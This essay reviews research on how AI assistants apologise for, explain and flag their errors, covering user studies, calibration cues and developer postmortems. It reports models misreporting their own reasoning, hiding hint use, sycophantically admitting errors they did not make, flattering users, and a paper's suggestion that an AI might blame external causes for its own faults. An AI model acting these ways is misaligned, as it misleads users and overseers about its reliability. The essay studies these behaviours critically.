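Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 participants to choose between pairs of apologies for errors by chatbots that run on language models. The participants read about a user called Alice, who noticed that a chatbot had given the wrong time for a reservation, invented an academic reference, or suggested nursing or teaching because she was a woman. A *rote* apology just said sorry, an *explanatory* one gave a cause, and an *empathic* one acknowledged the effect on Alice. All ended with the same corrected answer.

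| Error | Cause in the explanatory apology | Preferred apology |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | The chatbot hadn't accounted for a time zone | Explanatory |
| Invented reference | It generates text from patterns in its training data and doesn't verify it in real time | No clear preference |
| Gender stereotype | It had made a biased assumption that reflected stereotypes in its training data | Empathic |

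The time zone explanation sounds like a single oversight, while generating text without checking it is a stable cause that could affect almost any answer. Participants clearly preferred an explanation for the wrong time, but not for the invented reference. People may like explanations that keep the fault small, but the errors also differed, so the result could equally reflect how people feel about invented references. Participants also said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the invented reference.

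People's preferences are weak evidence of what they would do next. After admitting that it doesn't verify its answers, the chatbot offered Alice a second reference, and she replied that it sounded right. The new reference was real, but the chatbot's admission had given Alice a strong reason to check it. Participants didn't decide whether to check it, so the study tested neither reliance nor calibration.

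Participants' comments show that people can forgive an error and still expect it to recur. One participant, commenting on the invented reference, wrote that they wouldn't be angry about a single mistake but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again because they would expect another. Others said the AI could learn or improve, in about 14% of comments on the invented reference and 10% of those on the wrong time. About 12% of people who rejected an explanatory apology said it made excuses or shifted the blame.

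In an experiment with 261 people, which TU Dortmund summarised in 2026, humanlike responses and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally after a simulated failure. However, people who got the technical explanation were more likely to keep using the system. Continued use isn't evidence of calibration, because it could include accepting wrong answers.

Who points out the error may also matter. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that when a social chatbot corrected its own false claim, people changed their beliefs as much as when an outside source corrected it, and they still saw the chatbot as trustworthy and expert. Self-correction worked well for that claim, but it could mislead people about other claims if they conclude that a chatbot that catches one of its errors will catch the rest.

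### What can an assistant truthfully say about its own error?

If a user shows B a reliable source for the treaty's date, B can truthfully say its answer was wrong and give the right date. It is much harder for B to say why it made the error or how often it makes similar ones. The conversation shows one error, which A could also have made.

Language models readily explain their own behaviour, but their explanations can be false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible, but it didn't match the process the researchers had found.

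In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team added hints to questions and looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may describe themselves more accurately, but when an assistant says "I forgot the time zone," the user can't tell whether that caused the error or is just a common reason for getting times wrong.

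A model may apologise when it has made no error. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that an early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its correct answers. Users of such a model could not learn its weaknesses by counting its apologies, because it would apologise for right and wrong answers alike.

Developers' published guidelines allow an assistant to admit that it doesn't know whether an error was isolated. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, asks the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so should influence what the user does. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks Claude to convey no more or less confidence than it has, and to take ownership of its mistakes. An assistant could satisfy both by saying, "That date was wrong, and I don't know whether I get other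 dates wrong." Calling the error a one-off would satisfy them only if the assistant had evidence about similar questions.

The promise "I'll be more careful next time" is also doubtful, because a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model. The correction may affect later answers in the same conversation, or in others if the assistant has a memory feature, but it doesn't repair whatever produced the error. Some participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study expected the chatbot to learn from its mistake, so the promise could confirm a false belief.

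An assistant could say more if it had better evidence. Its developer could give it a list of measured failure patterns, as long as the list described the current version. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would be wrong to report DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting letters as its own. An assistant with web search could also test itself by answering ten similar questions and then looking up the answers. On ten dates, B would get about seven wrong and A about one, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The assistant could then report how many it got wrong without guessing at the cause.

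### What developers have said about real failures

Developers can examine many users' conversations, test their models and compare versions, so they have far better evidence than an assistant talking to one person. But they sometimes report a small number or a successful fix in a way that could lead readers to think it covers more than it does.

In its 2024 account of the glue-on-pizza episode, Google admitted to patterns in rare errors and said that AI Overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries. An answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy, so that figure isn't an error rate, though it is easy to mistake for one. When Oumi tested the summaries in February 2026, about 9% were wrong, which is more than 600,000 times Google's figure but doesn't contradict it.

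Oumi's tests don't show whether the weaknesses Google described in 2024 remained. In January 2026, Google responded to complaints about liver tests more narrowly than it had in 2024, removing summaries only for particular searches.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It first said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. In a longer account in May, it said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

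So OpenAI described both a fault in one update and a longer-standing gap in its testing. Withdrawing the update removed the fault, but people could easily have concluded that it had also fixed flattery in general. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Their study covered several companies and didn't test the withdrawn update, so it shows that flattery wasn't limited to that release but doesn't show that OpenAI's repair failed.

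Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem is the most detailed of these statements. After users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers had got worse, Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that ran its models. It denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

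Although misrouted requests were uncommon, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The problem tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore accurately report repeated failures while a colleague accurately reported noticing none.

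These errors don't fit "slip" or "lasting fault" very well. They recurred under particular conditions, but users couldn't tell which server they had reached, and the cause lasted only until engineers fixed it. Anthropic also admitted that its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, but the dates it published let users recheck work from those weeks.

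### Is it better to reassure people?

The best argument for reassurance is that people may give up on a useful system after one error. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, participants abandoned an algorithm that had outperformed a human. In the 2026 study of apologies, reliance fell further after an AI's error than after a human's. Suppose B's users would get 60% of questions right without B. The table shows how many of 1,000 questions a user gets right after seeing a wrong date and deciding what to do.

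| What the user does | Right answers to 100 date questions | Right answers to 900 other questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops using B | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Accepts every answer from B | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Uses B for everything except dates | 60 | 873 | 933 |
| Uses B but looks up every date | 100 | 873 | 973 |

Telling a user who is about to stop using B that its error was just a slip would be false, but the user would get 300 more answers right by continuing to use it. The truth, that B is unreliable on dates, would add only 33 more right answers if the user then answered date questions from memory. A's error really was a slip, so it would be true to say so, and harmful to tell users that A has a fault with dates. A user who then answered the 100 date questions from memory would get 870 of the 1,000 questions right instead of 900. A developer who knows that an error is isolated, or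 has good evidence that the system is reliable elsewhere, should therefore say so.

But most users may not be about to stop using the AI. Potts and Sudhof found that people often give no sign of noticing a failure, and most of Jones and colleagues' students followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row. For people like these, the error may be a rare occasion to start checking. If B's user would have looked up every date after seeing a wrong one, but "it was just a slip" persuades them to accept every date instead, they end up with 73 fewer right answers.

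Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, show how harmful undeserved trust can be. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When people had that advice, they almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI and nearly twice as confident. The experiments exaggerate the danger of an ordinary assistant, because all of the advice was wrong, but B's dates come fairly close to those conditions.

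A developer can reassure users and warn them in the same statement. Telling B's users that "it gets about three in four dates wrong, but only 3% of other answers" gives them a reason to keep using it and a reason to look up dates. The experiments on apologies didn't test a statement like this. Participants usually got one cause for one failure and then reported their trust in the system as a whole, so they had little chance to trust some of its answers more than others.

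Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer whichever explanation restores trust. *Apologizing artificial intelligence* suggests that an AI might sometimes be justified in blaming external causes for its own faults. OwnYourAI gives the paper's example of a navigation aid that needs to keep its users calm in a dangerous situation. Calm could matter a great deal there, but if the aid has misread the map and blames a weak signal, its users may wait for the signal to return and then follow the next wrong direction.

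## What can an interface show about errors alongside each answer?

An interface can show a cue beside every answer, before anyone knows whether the answer is right. An explanation given after an error reaches only people who know about the error. The cue can be about the particular answer, such as a confidence score, the phrase "I'm not sure", a link to a source or a visible contradiction in the text. It can also be about the kind of question, such as a record showing that B got 73 of 100 dates wrong in tests.

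### Which cue suits which errors?

A cue about the individual answer, such as hedged wording, might help A's users. A record by kind of question can't, because it would show a 10% error rate for every kind. Suppose A hedges 150 of its 1,000 answers, and 60 of those are wrong. A user who checks 100 hedged answers will find about 40 errors, instead of the 10 expected from checking 100 answers at random. For B, the record is more useful, since it leads the user to 73 wrong dates even if B hedges none of them.

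A confidence cue works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Tan and colleagues found that confidence drops much less reliably on errors that a model repeats every time. Besides semantic entropy, they tried three ways of detecting a Llama model's errors on science questions. The probability the model assigned to its own words ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time when the errors varied, but only 63% when they repeated. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 76% for varied errors and 63% for repeated ones. A small program trained on the model's internal activity did best, with 92% and 79%. Adding evidence from another company's model, which was given the same answers, raised the score for repeated errors from 79% to 87%.

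The hardest errors to flag are those that a model repeats and that belong to no recognisable kind of question, because a record of past errors can't identify them in advance and the model's answers show little uncertainty. Users need an outside source or another model to catch them.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model's internal probabilities can contain useful information about its errors that its ordinary answers may not convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answers were right. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75–78% of the time, compared with 59–60% for the estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations.

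People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in one that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this condition by keeping only the ratings in which the wording and confidence happened to match, so nobody used an assistant whose wording was always informative. The better estimates didn't lead to better decisions, because people could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time,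 while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar limit. On one set of reasoning problems, people got 25% right alone and 54–60% right with an AI's prediction. Adding probabilities, heatmaps or explanations to the prediction did not detectably improve accuracy further.

Expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. Most also saw answers taken from Microsoft's search assistant, half of which were wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows how often people's final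 answers agreed with the AI's.

| Group and answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83% | 52% |

First-person hedges raised users' overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, but that increase could be due to chance, and the two hedged groups did not differ reliably in accuracy. People who never saw the AI were 74% accurate, slightly better than the first-person group.

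The researchers placed the hedges at random, so whether an answer was hedged was unrelated to whether it was wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, the share who reported searching the internet themselves rose from 23% for unhedged answers to 34% for hedged ones. These people also seem to have been more careful with unhedged answers, agreeing with 56% of the wrong ones rather than 67%, though the two figures come from separate statistical models.

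Random hedging looks good in this experiment partly because the AI was wrong half the time. By the table's figures, a first-person hedge prevents about 8 errors per 100 wrong answers but leads to 3 fewer correct decisions per 100 right ones. At those rates, hedging improves users' accuracy only if at least a quarter of the hedged answers are wrong. If an assistant with 90% accuracy hedged at random, its users would lose about two points of accuracy on the hedged answers. These are rough estimates because the breakdown was exploratory, but they suggest that an assistant shouldn't hedge everything.

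The wording also affected what people thought caused the doubt. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but did not lower their ratings of its trustworthiness.

### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that compared showing people explanations with showing them links to sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult questions and saw a language model's answer to each, which was either right or wrong.

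| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction. Even without explanations or sources, people often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

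Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. Users can't take that for granted, because the European Broadcasting Union found sourcing problems in AI answers about news.

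Contradictions in an explanation can also signal that the answer is wrong. For example, an AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People still agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally and appeared in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

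Showing sources also seems to help people judge claims from data analysis. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot with citations that open the analysis behind each claim. People rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than without any support, and incorrect claims as less accurate. The ratings measure whether people believed the claims, not what they did with them.

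### When the cue is wrong

Users can't easily tell whether a confidence score is reliable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify the American city in a photo, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

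The wrong scores affected decisions as expected. The misuse rate, a measure of following wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. The disuse rate, a measure of rejecting right advice, was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one. Advice raised people's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the confidence was calibrated and by about 7 when it was too high or too low.

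In a second experiment, another 126 people learned whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback during ten practice photos. About three quarters now recognised the over- or underconfidence. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. Trust in the AI's predictions dropped from 5.2 to 4.4, although they were as accurate as before.

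Calling an AI overconfident describes a lasting fault, so this is one of the closer tests of how people react when told that a system errs systematically. They became warier, but distrusted the AI too broadly. The notice may have contributed, because its example showed a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy (90% versus 70%), twice the real gap of 10 points. That can't be the whole explanation, because trust also fell when people learned that their AI was *more* accurate than it claimed. A notice that gave a correction, such as "subtract ten points", might have worked better, since people in Li and Steyvers' experiment could learn to adjust such scores with enough feedback.

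*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 conference paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, examined what happens when confidence labels on individual answers mislead. Its 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice that was right half the time and labeled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched its correctness (high confidence for right advice, low for wrong advice), and by 2 points when it didn't.

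With misleading confidence labels, people more often abandoned a right answer for wrong advice (the index rose from 0.14 to 0.46) and kept a wrong answer despite right advice (0.54 to 6.29). An index above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it, so a low-confidence label led them to dismiss most of the advice that could have corrected them.

Users should expect less than this 20-point gain from an ordinary calibrated score. A calibrated AI that states 80% confidence is still wrong one time in five, and Fregosi and colleagues would count those confident errors as miscalibrated. The two sets of puzzles also differed and came in a fixed order, so the puzzles may account for some of the gain.

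A confidence score can also be right on average but misleading for one kind of question. This would happen if the interface showed "90% confident" beside every one of B's answers. Developers who want to display confidence therefore need to test the scores separately for different kinds of question.

### Who checks?

Most of these cues depend on users checking the answers that need checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three. They could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

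Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. People checked about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, with no detectable difference. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere, and they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because their checks had exposed errors.

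People were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. This would be sensible if they could judge the difficulty, but they also rejected more right answers on those questions.

Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, such as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Searching for a treaty's date should usually be more helpful. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate than people who didn't, but this doesn't show that a second chatbot would help someone who doesn't normally use one.

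The chatbot's style also mattered. Half the participants had a warm version, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). The estimate for right answers was almost as large, though not quite significant (p = 0.057), so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth didn't reliably lower their accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. A friendly tone, like the length of an explanation, can persuade people without indicating whether the answer is right.

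### An illustration for assistant B

Nobody has tested the following illustrative interface as a whole. When a user asks assistant B for a date, a notice appears under the answer: "In tests, this assistant got 73 of 100 dates wrong, and 3 of 100 other answers." A "Check this date" button beside the notice opens a reliable page at the relevant passage. Other answers don't have this notice.

Users wouldn't have to memorise B's weaknesses before they start, or recognise a date question for themselves. They would also see the notice only when it applied, which should make it harder to tune out than a standing disclaimer. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately:

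| Part of the interface | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A notice with an error rate, only on the weak kind of question | Cabrera and colleagues | Clear help with two similar woodpeckers, but no reliable gain in overall accuracy over the AI alone |
| A link for checking | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Less agreement with wrong answers and more with right ones |
| A prompt to doubt the answer | Kim, Liao and colleagues | More searching and less agreement with wrong answers |
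| An error rate for the other answers | None of these experiments | Unknown |

In the closest experiment, by Cabrera and colleagues, everyone who used the AI had read that it was 90% accurate overall, so the notes added information about where it failed, as B's notice would. But the AI classified reviews and images, and the experiment offered no way to check its answers.

Users might not click the button. In the experiment with sources, people clicked a link in about 26% of the cases that offered one. If B's users checked 26 of their 100 dates, they would find about 19 errors and miss 54. A notice that three in four dates are wrong might well persuade more people to click, but this is a guess.

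The software would also have to recognise date questions, and the stated error rate would have to allow for questions it misclassifies. Suppose it flags 90 of the 100 date questions and, by mistake, 45 of the other 900. About 67 of the 135 flagged answers, or 50%, would be wrong, so a notice stating 73% would exaggerate the error rate. The developer should measure the error rate among the answers that get the notice.

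If the software can recognise a date question and find a reliable page, it could also give B the page before B answers, which would prevent many of the errors. The notice makes more sense where an automatic lookup is too slow or expensive, or where the sources disagree and a person has to choose between them.
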